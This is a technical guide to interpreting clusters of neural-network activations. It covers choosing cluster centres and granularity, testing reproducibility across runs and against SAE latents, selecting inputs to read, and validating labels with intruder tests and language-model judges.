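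The mean is the sensible default for naming a cluster. Its nearest member is still a real activation, and has the highest average similarity to the rest of the cluster. Exemplars are more useful for following a cluster from one layer or model to another, because researchers can run the input that produced an exemplar through the other network.

### What the number of clusters does to a centre

A centre has no meaning independent of how finely the researcher has divided the data. Rumbelow shows this with 300 short prompts such as "40 (blue) red", each made of a number, a colour in brackets and a different final colour. She clustered the activations at the final word with different thresholds and compared the regions with two ways of sorting the prompts. Agreement is 1 when the regions match a sorting exactly and about 0 when they match no better than chance (the measure is the adjusted Rand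 index):

| Regions | Agreement with final colour | Agreement with ordered colour pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

With three regions, a centre stands for "ends in red". With seven, it stands for something like "red after blue", and with 29, even prompts with the same two colours can fall into different regions. None of these is the correct number. In a variant where yellow appeared only in brackets, yellow never got its own region at any reported setting. It only divided the regions for red and blue, as language does in her example of French and English colour words.

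More clusters preserve more information. Rumbelow trained classifiers to predict attributes of a text, such as its topic or sentiment, from the share of its tokens in each region. With 203 regions, they reached 82% of the accuracy of classifiers trained on the full activations, and with 20,295 regions they reached 90.5%. If people have to read the labels, a hundred times as many is a lot of extra work for that gain.

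Some researchers choose the number of clusters, k, that gives the most reproducible clusters, but with k-means this can select the wrong number. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives an example with three true groups, one on the left and two on the right. With k = 2, k-means merges the two on the right every time, so the result is perfectly stable but wrong. *Clustering Stability* (2010), a review of these methods, describes ways to normalise the stability scores but concludes that even this basic step has not been studied enough. It is safer to choose k for the level of detail the question needs, then check which clusters are reproducible.

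### Matching clusters between runs

A simple reproducibility test is to run the clustering again with another random start (a different seed) or on a resample of the data. Cluster 7 in one run has no connection with cluster 7 in the next, so the researcher first has to pair them up. Suppose the centres from runs A and B have these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
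| A2 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Matching each A cluster to its nearest B cluster pairs both A1 and A2 with B1 and leaves B2 unmatched. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total of 1.85, while pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 2.28, the highest possible. A1 and A2 then count as reproduced, with cosines of 0.85 and 0.88, but A3 is doubtful at 0.55.

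Matched centres can still have rather different members. Jaccard overlap checks the members directly, by dividing the number of inputs in both clusters by the number in either. If a cluster of 100 messages matches a cluster of 120 in the second run and they share 80, the overlap is 80/140 = 0.57. The statistician Christian Hennig built a test on this measure, which R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* describes. It draws a new sample from the data with replacement, clusters it, finds the most similar new cluster for each original one, and averages the overlap over, ideally, 100 repetitions. The guidelines are:

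- 0.85 or more: the cluster is highly stable.
- 0.75 or more: the value to expect of a valid, stable cluster.
- 0.6 to 0.75: there is a pattern in the data, but which inputs belong to it is very uncertain.
- below 0.6: the cluster should not be trusted.

These are rules of thumb, and the documentation warns that an inflexible method can produce clusters that are stable but not valid.

Cosines between centres make clusters look more reproducible than overlaps do, because averaging cancels the differences between individual members. *Word Embeddings* (2020) found this upward bias after averaging word vectors from two separately trained sets. For clusters, the size of the effect follows from the formula for R. If two separate samples of N members are drawn from the same cluster, the dot product of their means is s on average and each mean has a length of about R, so the cosine between the means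 is about s/R². With N = 50 and s = 0.25, this is 0.25/0.265 = 0.94, even though the average cosine between individual members is only 0.25. A matched cosine of 0.94 therefore shows that the centre is well determined, but the cluster may still be loose.

A matched cosine should also be compared with a chance level, since the best of several thousand candidates will be fairly close by luck. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs on networks that solve physics equations, estimates this level by matching two sets of random vectors of the same size. For cluster centres, the random vectors should have the same overall spread as the activations, or the chance level will be too low.

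### Predicting which clusters will come back

Rumbelow looked for a way to identify unreliable regions without a second run. She built five sets of regions from the same data in different orders, at each of three thresholds, and matched the region means with the Hungarian algorithm. Her score for a region with N members and mean length R is

D = log₁₀(N R²)

A region of 1,000 members with R = 0.5 has D = log₁₀(250) = 2.4, while one of 10 members with R = 0.9 has D = 0.9. The rank correlation between D and a region's average matched cosine was about 0.68 at all three thresholds, although the number of regions ranged from about 300 to 4,900. Depending on the threshold, the fifth of regions with the highest D had average matched cosines of 0.80 to 0.83, and the fifth with the lowest D had 0.59 to 0.62.

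Most of that predictive power comes from cluster size. The number of members alone gave correlations of 0.62 to 0.65, and R alone gave 0.30 to 0.43. Distrusting small clusters will therefore work nearly as well as computing D.

The formula for two samples helps explain the success of D and its limits. For large N, s/R² is about 1 − 1/(N R²), so D determines how closely two sample means should agree. At D = 2.4 the predicted cosine is 0.996, far above any of Rumbelow's averages. She attributes the gap to the regions' boundaries, which move when a different activation becomes the exemplar, so matched regions cover slightly different parts of the space. D can rank regions by reliability, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular region will reappear. K-means has no exemplars that depend on order, so its cosines may be higher or lower than these.

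### Seed dependence in sparse autoencoders

SAEs have the same problem, and Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured it on a larger scale in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initialisation, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In an SAE with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% in one with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Larger SAEs overlapped less. Across nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

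Some unshared latents had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the latent was active. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on fragments of words. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same latent.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared, again with a cut-off of 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. An older type of SAE had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but it captured 83% of the variance in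 the activations instead of 89%. A cruder description can be more reproducible, as with k-means when it uses too few clusters.

The unstable latents tended to respond to the form of the text. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. But together, the unstable latents of one SAE spanned much the same directions as those of another, so they were not random. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because there are many equally good ways to divide up a plane.

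Clusters can also be unstable when activations form a continuous band, because k-means has to cut the band somewhere and the cuts may move from run to run even though the band stays the same. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* describes the same instability where a boundary passes through a dense region. Neighbouring clusters that are unstable are worth merging and testing as one, since the union may be reproducible and deserve a single broader label.

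### Agreement with a different method

Repeating a procedure can reproduce its mistakes, so agreement with another method is useful additional evidence. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared clusters with SAE latents, but they clustered "susceptibilities" rather than activations. Susceptibilities estimate how each part of a network would respond if a particular word in context became slightly more common in the training data. They found 510 clusters among 780,000 words in context for Pythia-14M, a very small language model.

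No SAEs were available for that model, so the comparison used SAEs from its larger relative, Pythia-70M. A latent counted as active on a word if its value there was above a small minimum and in the top tenth of its values across the surrounding 60 tokens. It matched a cluster if it was active on at least 80% of up to 30 sampled members. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match, and nearly all the matching latents were active on fewer than 5% of words from other, randomly chosen clusters. For a cluster of "True" and "False" answers to mathematics problems, the matching latent was active on 90% of the sampled members and 0.2% of the words from other clusters.

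Half is a respectable share given the change of model and method, but the rule accepts broad matches. Gordon and colleagues have separate clusters for an opening bracket after a function name and one before a multiple-choice option. A latent active on every opening bracket could match both, and would still be rare in randomly chosen clusters, because few of them contain brackets. The match would support the label "opening bracket" but not the finer distinction. Under Rumbelow's stricter rule, which compares the top tokens on both sides, at most about 20% of her regions had a strong SAE counterpart. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into their match rate, because they put each word in one cluster while several latents can be active on it at once.

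They also tested whether the clusters held together in other models. They kept each cluster's members fixed, recomputed the susceptibilities in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and measured the share of each cluster's links to near neighbours that led outside the cluster. This share is about 1 for random sets of words, and it was well below 1 for the clusters in every model. But clustering the larger models from scratch produced only 241 to 358 clusters. A group of inputs can therefore stay together in another model even when a new clustering doesn't find it as a separate cluster, so it is worth testing the original members directly before concluding that a cluster has disappeared.

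## Choosing which inputs to read and writing the label

A cluster may have thousands of members, but whoever labels it will probably read fewer than 50, and a different selection could suggest a different label. The labeller usually reads the inputs nearest the centre, but can also sample members at random, sample from each of several bands of similarity to the centre, or read near misses, which are inputs just outside the cluster.

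| Reading list | What it reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest inputs | The pattern at the core of the cluster | The core may be a small part of the cluster |
| Random members | What most members share, and how many are exceptions | The pattern is harder to spot, and small subgroups may be absent |
| Members from successive bands | How far from the centre a label still fits | A label wide enough for every band may be too vague |
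| Near misses | What the cluster has in common with its neighbours | They may all come from one neighbouring cluster |

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found these trade-offs when they used a language model to label SAE latents. Labels based on the most active examples were often concise and specific but didn't cover the latent's weaker activations. Labels based on random examples covered more of the activations but sometimes described the strongest ones less well. When they took examples from each decile of the activation distribution, some labels became too broad to mean anything.

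### The nearest inputs are not very near

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost no inputs lie close to a cluster's centre. Suppose each of an input's 300 coordinates differs from the centre's by an independent draw from a standard Gaussian. The squared distance to the centre is then the sum of 300 squared differences that average 1 each, so the typical distance is √300, or about 17.3. Among 10,000 such inputs, the smallest distance is about 14.7, only 15% less. To get much closer, an input would need small differences in nearly all 300 coordinates.

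The nearest inputs are also far from each other. Their differences from the centre point in unrelated directions, roughly at right angles, so two inputs that are each 14.7 from the centre are about √(14.7² + 14.7²) = 20.8 apart. In a cluster of this shape, the ten nearest inputs would have no more in common than any other ten members. If the ten are strikingly similar, they may therefore come from a dense pocket that happens to be near the centre, like the glassware messages in the parcel company's cluster.

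Ranking by cosine similarity adds its own bias, towards exaggerated members of the cluster. If the same cluster's centre is 10 units from the average of the dataset, a typical member has a cosine of 10/√(10² + 300) = 0.5 with the centre, and the best of 10,000 has about 0.64. The top-ranked input ranks first mainly because it lies further out in the centre's direction, at about 13 units instead of 10. It therefore has more of whatever distinguishes the cluster from ordinary inputs than the centre itself has. This makes the pattern easier to see, but also makes it look stronger than it is in most members. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the exact figures will differ.

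### Rare words around the centre

*Top2Vec* (Angelov, 2020) is the usual reference for naming a topic by the words nearest its centroid. It places documents and words in one space, looks for dense areas of documents, and treats the centroid of each area as a topic. Its training pulls each document towards the words it contains, which is a reason to expect the words nearest a centroid to be informative, but most encoders are not trained this way.

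A few months earlier, Sia, Dalmia and Mielke (2020), in *Tired of Topic Models?*, had found a problem with reading the nearest words. They gave every word in a collection one vector, ran k-means with 20 clusters, and listed the ten words nearest each centre. They then took the 100 nearest words and kept the ten that were most frequent in the collection. These are two of their clusters from 20 Newsgroups, an archive of online discussions:

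| Word vectors | Ten nearest words | Ten most frequent of the nearest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | vram, vesa, cmos, portable, micron, nubus, digital, machine, motherboards, hardware | drive, hard, card, computer, chip, machine, video, hardware, clipper, controller |
| Spherical | detector, electromagnetic, magnetic, spectrometer, infrared, optical, velocity, radiation, solar, telescope | earth, nasa, satellite, orbit, surface, energy, radar, solar, spacecraft, electrical |

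Sia and colleagues concluded that the centres represent valid themes but are "surrounded by low frequency word types". Re-ranking by frequency raised the average coherence of the k-means lists across six kinds of word vectors from −0.57 to −0.06 on Reuters news stories and from −0.21 to 0.20 on 20 Newsgroups.

Those gains look large, but the coherence score itself favours frequent words. It is the average, over pairs of listed words, of normalised pointwise mutual information:

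NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the probability that a stretch of text contains word x, and p(x, y) is the probability that it contains both x and y. The score is 1 for words that only occur together, 0 for words that occur together as often as expected by chance, and −1 for words that never occur together.

Suppose we count by document, and 150 of 3,000 documents are about computer hardware. Two common hardware words, each in 60 of the 150, would share about 24 documents and score 0.62. Two rare hardware words, each in six of the 150, are just as specific to the topic, but 78% of the time they would share no documents and score −1.

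The unranked lists are better than their scores indicate. "Vram, vesa, cmos, nubus" identifies computer components more precisely than "drive, hard, card" does, at least for a reader who knows the terms. In the other cluster, re-ranking changes the likely label from "instruments for measuring radiation" to "space exploration". A reader can't tell from either list which label is right, because both contain only words near the centre. A random sample of the cluster's words would help.

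Sia and colleagues also tried weighting each word by its frequency during clustering, which moves the centre towards common words. On Reuters, this raised k-means coherence to −0.21 without re-ranking. Clustering words in context already applies some of this weighting, because a word contributes one activation each time it occurs.

### A default reading list

For most clusters, 50 inputs are a reasonable start:

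- the 10 nearest inputs
- 20 members, five from each quarter of the cluster after sorting by similarity to the centre
- 20 near misses, with no more than five from any one neighbouring cluster

The first 30 inputs follow the sampling in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which labels each latent from up to ten of its most active examples and five from each quartile of its nonzero activations. Paulo and colleagues show the labelling model 40 examples, while *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses 16, all from above the median activation. Including some members that were not selected for being close to the centre matters more than the total number.

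Each quarter should contain the same number of members. The 20 inputs are then much like a random sample, but more evenly spread. Bands of equal width in similarity are riskier because the outermost band may contain only a few outliers, and widening the label to cover them will make it too broad.

Twenty random members are enough to expose a badly wrong label. If all 20 have the property in the label, the property probably holds for at least 86% of the cluster, since a lower share would produce that result less than 5% of the time. A subgroup that makes up a tenth of the cluster has an 88% chance of appearing at least once. In the parcel company's cluster, where 8% of messages mention glass, one or two of the 20 would have mentioned it, and the analyst would have dropped the label "broken glass".

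The simplest near misses are the non-members with the highest cosine similarity to the centre. If the ten nearest inputs come from the whole dataset, some may already be non-members, and the researcher should examine those especially closely. To test the label fairly, the researcher should also set aside other members and near misses that the person writing it never sees.

### Duplicates, sources and context

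The ten nearest inputs may be ten copies of the same notice. Thielmann, Seifert and colleagues (2023) also name topics by their nearest words. In *Topics in the Haystack*, they compare the top words with each other and remove those whose similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.85. With one of their encoders, "economy" and "economies" have a similarity of 0.9, so only one would stay. The threshold doesn't carry over to other encoders. In the last layer of GPT-2, where random pairs have an average similarity of 0.997 before any correction, it would remove almost everything. It also helps to print how many copies each remaining input stands for, because if 40 of the 50 nearest inputs were forms of one word, that could be the most important fact about the cluster.

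One source can still fill a list with different inputs after duplicates are removed, so the list should also include at most one or two inputs per document, author or website. If nearly all of a cluster's members come from one source, the cluster needs a note about this, since the label may describe the source.

Readers also need to see each input as the encoder received it. Paulo and colleagues show 32 tokens per example and mark those where the latent is active, though they expect to miss latents that depend on longer passages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows the marked token and up to 32 tokens before it. This suits models that process text from left to right, because later words can easily affect the reader's guess even though they have no effect on the activation. The examples should also keep their formatting. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and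 Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* keeps all special characters because some latents are active specifically on them.

When a list mixes several groups, clustering the list again helps, as with a merged cluster. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* does this with the 100 images that most activate a neuron in an image classifier. The top images for neuron 35 included apples, sports and three pictures dominated by a net-like pattern. The top images for neuron 1 were all underwater scenes. A fine clustering setting split them into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral, while a coarser setting kept them together. Both of neuron 1's groups can fairly be labelled "underwater", but no useful label covers both the apples and the sports of neuron 35.

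Words can seem to share a meaning only because they come from similar passages. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model judge whether a latent has a single meaning, and instructs it to reject latents whose marked words have unrelated meanings or functions, even if the passages around them look similar. For example, ten words from football reports might be five players' names and five verbs. The label "football" describes the reports, but it doesn't explain why the encoder grouped those ten words and left out the other words in the reports.

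### When cleaning creates the pattern

Tidying a list in any way can make it look more coherent than the cluster is. For example, Chen and colleagues describe an optional filter for their prototype galleries. It starts with the 50 photographs with the highest average activation and keeps 20 that are similar according to CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions.

A filter like this could make a prototype appear to have a theme when it has none. Suppose 40% of the photographs in a collection show people. Fifty photographs chosen at random would include about 20 with people, and a filter that kept the 20 most similar to one another might keep mostly those.

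Chen and colleagues compared galleries with and without the filter, for prototypes with names such as frontal faces, sports scenes and text, and judged that the meanings stayed the same. This is reassuring for the prototypes they show, but their control is less convincing. They contrasted the prototypes with principal components, the directions of greatest variance in the same features, and found no coherent theme in the components' images. The control galleries show the 20 images with the highest values, apparently unfiltered, so if the prototype galleries were filtered, some of the contrast would come from the filter.

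Less conspicuous cleaning can have the same effect. In the study that split neuron 35, outlier removal left 52 of the top 100 images, and the net-like group disappeared because it had fewer than five images. Thielmann and colleagues keep only nouns in their vocabulary, and Sia and colleagues remove punctuation, digits and very common words before clustering. These choices make sense for finding the topics of documents, but someone who made them while inspecting an encoder could not find a cluster of full stops and might give a topical label to a cluster of past-tense verbs. It is safest to keep the raw list beside the cleaned one, record how many inputs each step removed, and clean any control lists the same way.

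### Sharpening a label with near misses

A label has to fit the cluster and exclude its neighbours, but a list of the cluster's members only shows whether the label fits. Suppose every example is a request to reorganise existing computer code. "Help with programming" and "refactoring code" both fit, so the reader has to check the neighbouring clusters to choose between them. If those contain requests to find bugs and write new programs, "help with programming" describes them too, and only "refactoring code" distinguishes the cluster.

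*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with its Claude models, makes this comparison. Claude summarises each conversation, a sentence encoder turns the summary into a vector, and k-means groups the vectors. To name a cluster, Claude reads 50 of its summaries, chosen at random rather than by nearness to the centre, and the 50 summaries from other clusters that are nearest its centre. Claude is instructed to write a name of at most ten words that reflects most of the first group and distinguishes it from the second.

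Tamkin and colleagues checked the cluster names by hand and found them accurate for 99% of 100 clusters of ordinary conversations and 96% of 83 clusters of conversations that safety tools had flagged. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. When names for the flagged clusters were faulty, they were most often too generic about the type of harm.

Researchers also tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations about 20 known topics. After Clio formed and named its clusters, Claude assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. Clio's results matched the true topic for 94% of conversations, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of conversations, about 18 harmful or unethical topics, 84% matched.

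This is good evidence that the whole process works, but weak evidence for the near misses in particular. The topics were as broad as "financial planning and investment", so a cluster with a vague name could still be assigned to the right one. Clio's task is also easier than naming raw activations, because the summaries have already removed much of the original wording and format.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured the value of contrast more directly, for latents of image SAEs. They showed a language model two photographs that were similar overall but differed strongly in a latent's activation, and asked which activated the latent more. Guessing would be right half the time. On a dataset of North American birds with DINOv3 activations, the model was right 66.3% of the time when it saw the images that most activated the latent, and 73.0% when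 it also saw images with low activation. Adding the low-activation images improved accuracy in all eight combinations of dataset and encoder, by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The gain was smallest on ImageNet, whose categories are less alike than bird species or car models.

A written description did worse than the most active images in all eight combinations, with 62.8% on the birds. The same language model wrote the descriptions from the most active images alone, so descriptions based on contrast might do better. Even a good label loses information, so anyone who publishes one should also publish the examples.

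### Who writes the label, and when there should be none

People can label a few dozen clusters by hand, but most researchers now use a language model to label thousands. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, asked ChatGPT to label clusters of words from the last layer of BERT. Human judges found 90.7% of the labels acceptable, and rated about three quarters of those accurate rather than imprecise. They rated ChatGPT's label at least as good as an existing human label for 75.5% of clusters.

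Current models are much stronger, but several of ChatGPT's mistakes came from the prompt that Mousi and colleagues used. It asked for a short label that best described a list of words, and ChatGPT nearly always answered with a topic. ChatGPT called a cluster of third-person singular verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles" and a cluster of hyphenated words "Superlative and ordinal adjectives". People attributed 16.7% of the clusters to a lexical property, such as hyphenation or abbreviation, but ChatGPT did so for only 1.1%. A different prompt asked for a sequence of letters that the words shared and allowed the answer "NA", which corrected all the errors on those clusters. A labelling prompt should therefore mention spelling, grammar, position and format as possible answers alongside meaning.

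The prompt should also allow the answer "no common pattern". Human annotators had earlier found 26 of the clusters uninterpretable, and ChatGPT labelled 21 of them. Mousi and colleagues count this as a success, and some of the labels, such as "US State Abbreviations", may well describe patterns that people had missed. But the original prompt didn't give ChatGPT the option to decline, so a label alone is not evidence that a cluster has a pattern.

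Almost any short list will seem to have a theme if the reader can choose from enough possible themes. Suppose there are 100 unrelated properties, each of which holds for 30% of all inputs. In about one in seven lists of ten random inputs, at least eight of the ten will share one of those properties. With lists of 20, the chance that at least 16 share one is below one in 1,000. Using a longer list therefore makes invented labels less likely, as does allowing the reader to leave the label blank.

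Researchers can also let the model label everything and discard the labels that later fail a test, as Paulo and colleagues do. This works only if the test is hard enough to catch vague labels. A researcher can both test the labels and let the model decline to give one, and can also mix a few lists of random inputs with the real ones. If the model confidently labels the random lists too, it is not using the option to decline.

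It also helps to have a second labeller. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses two language models, each of which tests the other's descriptions, so a label is less likely to work only because the same model wrote and interpreted it. Refusals need separate handling, because a blocked request doesn't mean the cluster has no pattern. In the BERT study, ChatGPT's content filter blocked ten requests, including one for a cluster of words about crime and assault.

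### From "numerical data" to a precise label

Given only the list of words in one BERT cluster, ChatGPT labelled it "Numerical Data". The label is correct but could be more precise, because it also fits other clusters Mousi and colleagues describe, which contain sums of money, percentages and baseball scores.

They then added ten sentences in which the words had appeared, and the label became "Cricket Scores". In three of them, a total of 285 might prove impressive on a difficult pitch, the English county side Gloucestershire finishes on 315 for seven, and a team makes 481 for six. Adding context corrected about a quarter of the errors left after they set aside the blocked requests and the clusters based on form.

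The next steps are hypothetical, but a careful reader would try them. The numbers 285, 315 and 481 are all team totals, so "cricket team totals" is a narrower candidate. The Gloucestershire sentence also mentions a batter's individual score of 105. If individual scores like this are members, "cricket scores" has the right breadth, but if they are among the near misses, "cricket team totals" is better. The reader would also look for numbers in cricket reports that aren't scores, such as a player's number of matches. If those are members too, the label should be "numbers in cricket reports".

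Suppose individual scores and match counts are near misses, and 18 of the 20 members sampled from across the cluster are team totals. The finished entry might then read: "Team totals in cricket reports; 18 of 20 sampled members fit, and the other two are rugby scores; excludes individual batters' scores."

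## Testing the label on inputs it was not written from

The entry for the cricket cluster fits 18 of 20 sampled members, but whoever wrote it had already read those 20. A fair test uses the inputs that were set aside. It makes sense to first have a judge decide, without seeing any label, whether the members belong together, because if they have nothing in common, rewriting the label won't help. The next step is to test whether the label predicts which inputs are members. Members can belong together and still have a bad label, as when ChatGPT labelled a cluster of third-person verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles".

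### Finding the intruder

The standard test of whether items belong together comes from research on topic models. In 2009, Jonathan Chang and colleagues showed people six words at a time. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) explains that five were the most frequent words of a topic, and the sixth was an intruder, rare in that topic but frequent in another. Given *drive, hard, card, orbit, computer, chip*, most people would pick *orbit* as the intruder. The score, which *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) calls model precision, is the share of people who choose the intruder.

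People can also rate a topic, usually on a three-point scale, according to *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021). Finding an intruder is a stricter test, because imagining a theme that isn't there doesn't help a person find it. Chang and colleagues also found that topics were less coherent in models that gave the text a higher likelihood, so a model with a better statistical fit doesn't necessarily produce groups that people can recognise.

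The test also works with whole texts. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used it on topics that a language model had extracted from chatbot users' conversations and comments. Annotators saw five summaries from one topic and one from another, and found the intruder 93% to 98% of the time, against 17% by guessing. The summaries already stated what each conversation was for, so the task was much easier than judging raw text.

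Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to SAE latents. For a cluster of words in context, their procedure would look like this:

1. Sort the members by similarity to the centre and divide them into ten bands of equal size, called deciles.
2. Choose a decile at random and draw four members from it.
3. Draw one intruder from another cluster.
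4. Cut all five to the same length, mark the word that each activation belongs to, and shuffle them.
5. Ask a judge who has seen no label which one doesn't belong.
6. Repeat with new inputs and record the share of correct answers. Guessing gives 20%.

Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges for 56 latents from four layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

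A score of 65% overstates how often the judges saw the pattern, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) notes that people who can't interpret a topic typically choose an intruder at random. If the judges either saw the pattern or guessed with a 20% chance of being right, they saw it in about 56% of trials, since 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.2 ≈ 0.65.

### Reading a small result

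Suppose a judge finds the intruder in 10 of 20 trials. The probability of doing at least this well by guessing is

P = Σ C(20, i) × 0.2ⁱ × 0.8²⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from 10 to 20

Here C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials are correct. The sum is about 0.003, so guessing is a poor explanation. For eight or more correct answers the probability is 0.03, and for seven or more it is 0.09.

Ten correct answers out of 20 is good evidence that the cluster's members share something, but it measures how much only roughly, since the judge's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Among 1,000 clusters with no pattern, we should also expect about three to get at least 10 correct answers by chance, and about 32 to get at least eight.

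Beating chance is also a weak standard. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the intruder test on 141 latents from a network that predicts protein shapes, with 24 to 54 trials for each. Sixty-one latents did better than chance at the 5% significance level, but only 17 reached 50% accuracy, their threshold for calling a latent interpretable.

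The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. They aren't if the same few members keep reappearing, or if a person learns the pattern in early trials and uses it in later ones. Paulo and Belrose reduced the second problem by mixing trials from different latents. A language model can do each trial without the earlier ones in its context.

### From the core to the edge

Drawing all four members from one decile allows a separate score for each part of the cluster. Paulo and Belrose found that accuracy was up to 20% higher in the highest decile than in the lowest, though even the lowest was well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% in every decile. A cluster like the "environment" one, whose least similar members concern numerals, croissants and HIV, would probably score well in its top decile and badly in its bottom one, a difference that an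 average over all ten would hide.

They also tried a version in which all five examples activated the same latent, but one came from a different decile. When four came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the intruder 51% of the time. When four came from a low decile and the intruder from a high one, accuracy could fall to about 13%, worse than guessing. The strong example probably looked like the most typical of the five, so the model chose a weak one.

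An intruder test can check whether a cluster's nearest inputs represent the rest by mixing one distant member of the cluster with four near ones. If a judge can easily pick out the distant member, a label based on the near ones may not apply further out. If the judge does no better than chance (20%), either the core and the edge look alike or the judge can't see a pattern in either. The ordinary intruder test, which takes the intruder from outside the cluster, distinguishes those two cases.

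### People and language models as judges

A person can manage a few hundred trials, so large tests need a language model as the judge. Paulo and Belrose compared several models with the human scores on the 56 latents. The correlation measures whether a model and a person find the same latents easy:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
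| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

On a smaller set of 40 latents, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures are imprecise because each latent had only three to five trials, but the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

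Although the scores were highly correlated, the people mostly did better than Claude. The smallest Llama model found only 27% of intruders, so a weak judge can make coherent groups look incoherent. Paulo and Belrose considered the human lead a good sign, because it suggested that the models weren't using convoluted patterns that people would miss. Current models are far more capable and may use such patterns. A few dozen human trials on the same clusters would show whether a high score reflects something a person can see.

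Using a sentence encoder as the judge takes less compute but works poorly. Paulo and Belrose used a small encoder to check whether examples of a latent were closer to each other than to other text. Its results were close to chance except in the highest decile, and its scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human scores. The encoder compared whole passages and mostly did not capture which word activated the latent.

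### Decoy lists and matching tests

In a 2026 experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the judge compared a whole list with a decoy. The experimenter cut 50,000 documents to 512 tokens each, ran them through the model, and saved the layer-20 activations of every token except the first, nearly 25 million in all. They centred a random million of these activations, scaled them to length 1, and ran k-means with 64 clusters. They then repeatedly split every cluster in two until there were 2,048.

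Each trial used two lists of 20 marked tokens in context. One held the 20 inputs nearest the centre of a single cluster, with duplicates removed. The other, a decoy, held one input from each of 20 other clusters. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to identify which list came from a single cluster, so guessing would be right half the time. It was right in about 97% of 500 trials, and accuracy with 64 clusters was almost as high as with 2,048. When the lists came from SAE latents instead, it was right about 79% of the time.

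This is weak evidence that clusters are more coherent than latents. The experimenter points out that each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidate inputs, so the top 20 were roughly the top 0.01%. Each of the SAE's 65,536 latents had only about 39 candidates, so the top 20 were about half of them and included many weak examples. A fairer comparison would draw 20 inputs at random from each cluster and 20 from all the inputs that activate each latent.

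The decoy test is also easy to pass. A cluster of one repeated word would pass it every time, because 20 occurrences of "in" look nothing like 20 unrelated words. The experiment produced several such clusters, including three that the experimenter labelled "in" after a verb, "in" within medical contexts and "in" at the start of a sentence. A judge can recognise any of them from the word alone, so the test can't confirm the rest of the label. For the medical cluster, a useful decoy would be occurrences of "in" from the other clusters.

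In a long list, a minority of the inputs can also determine the result. If six of the 20 inputs were about football and the other 14 had nothing in common, the judge would probably still recognise the list. In an intruder test on the same 20 inputs, only 6% of trials would include three or more football inputs.

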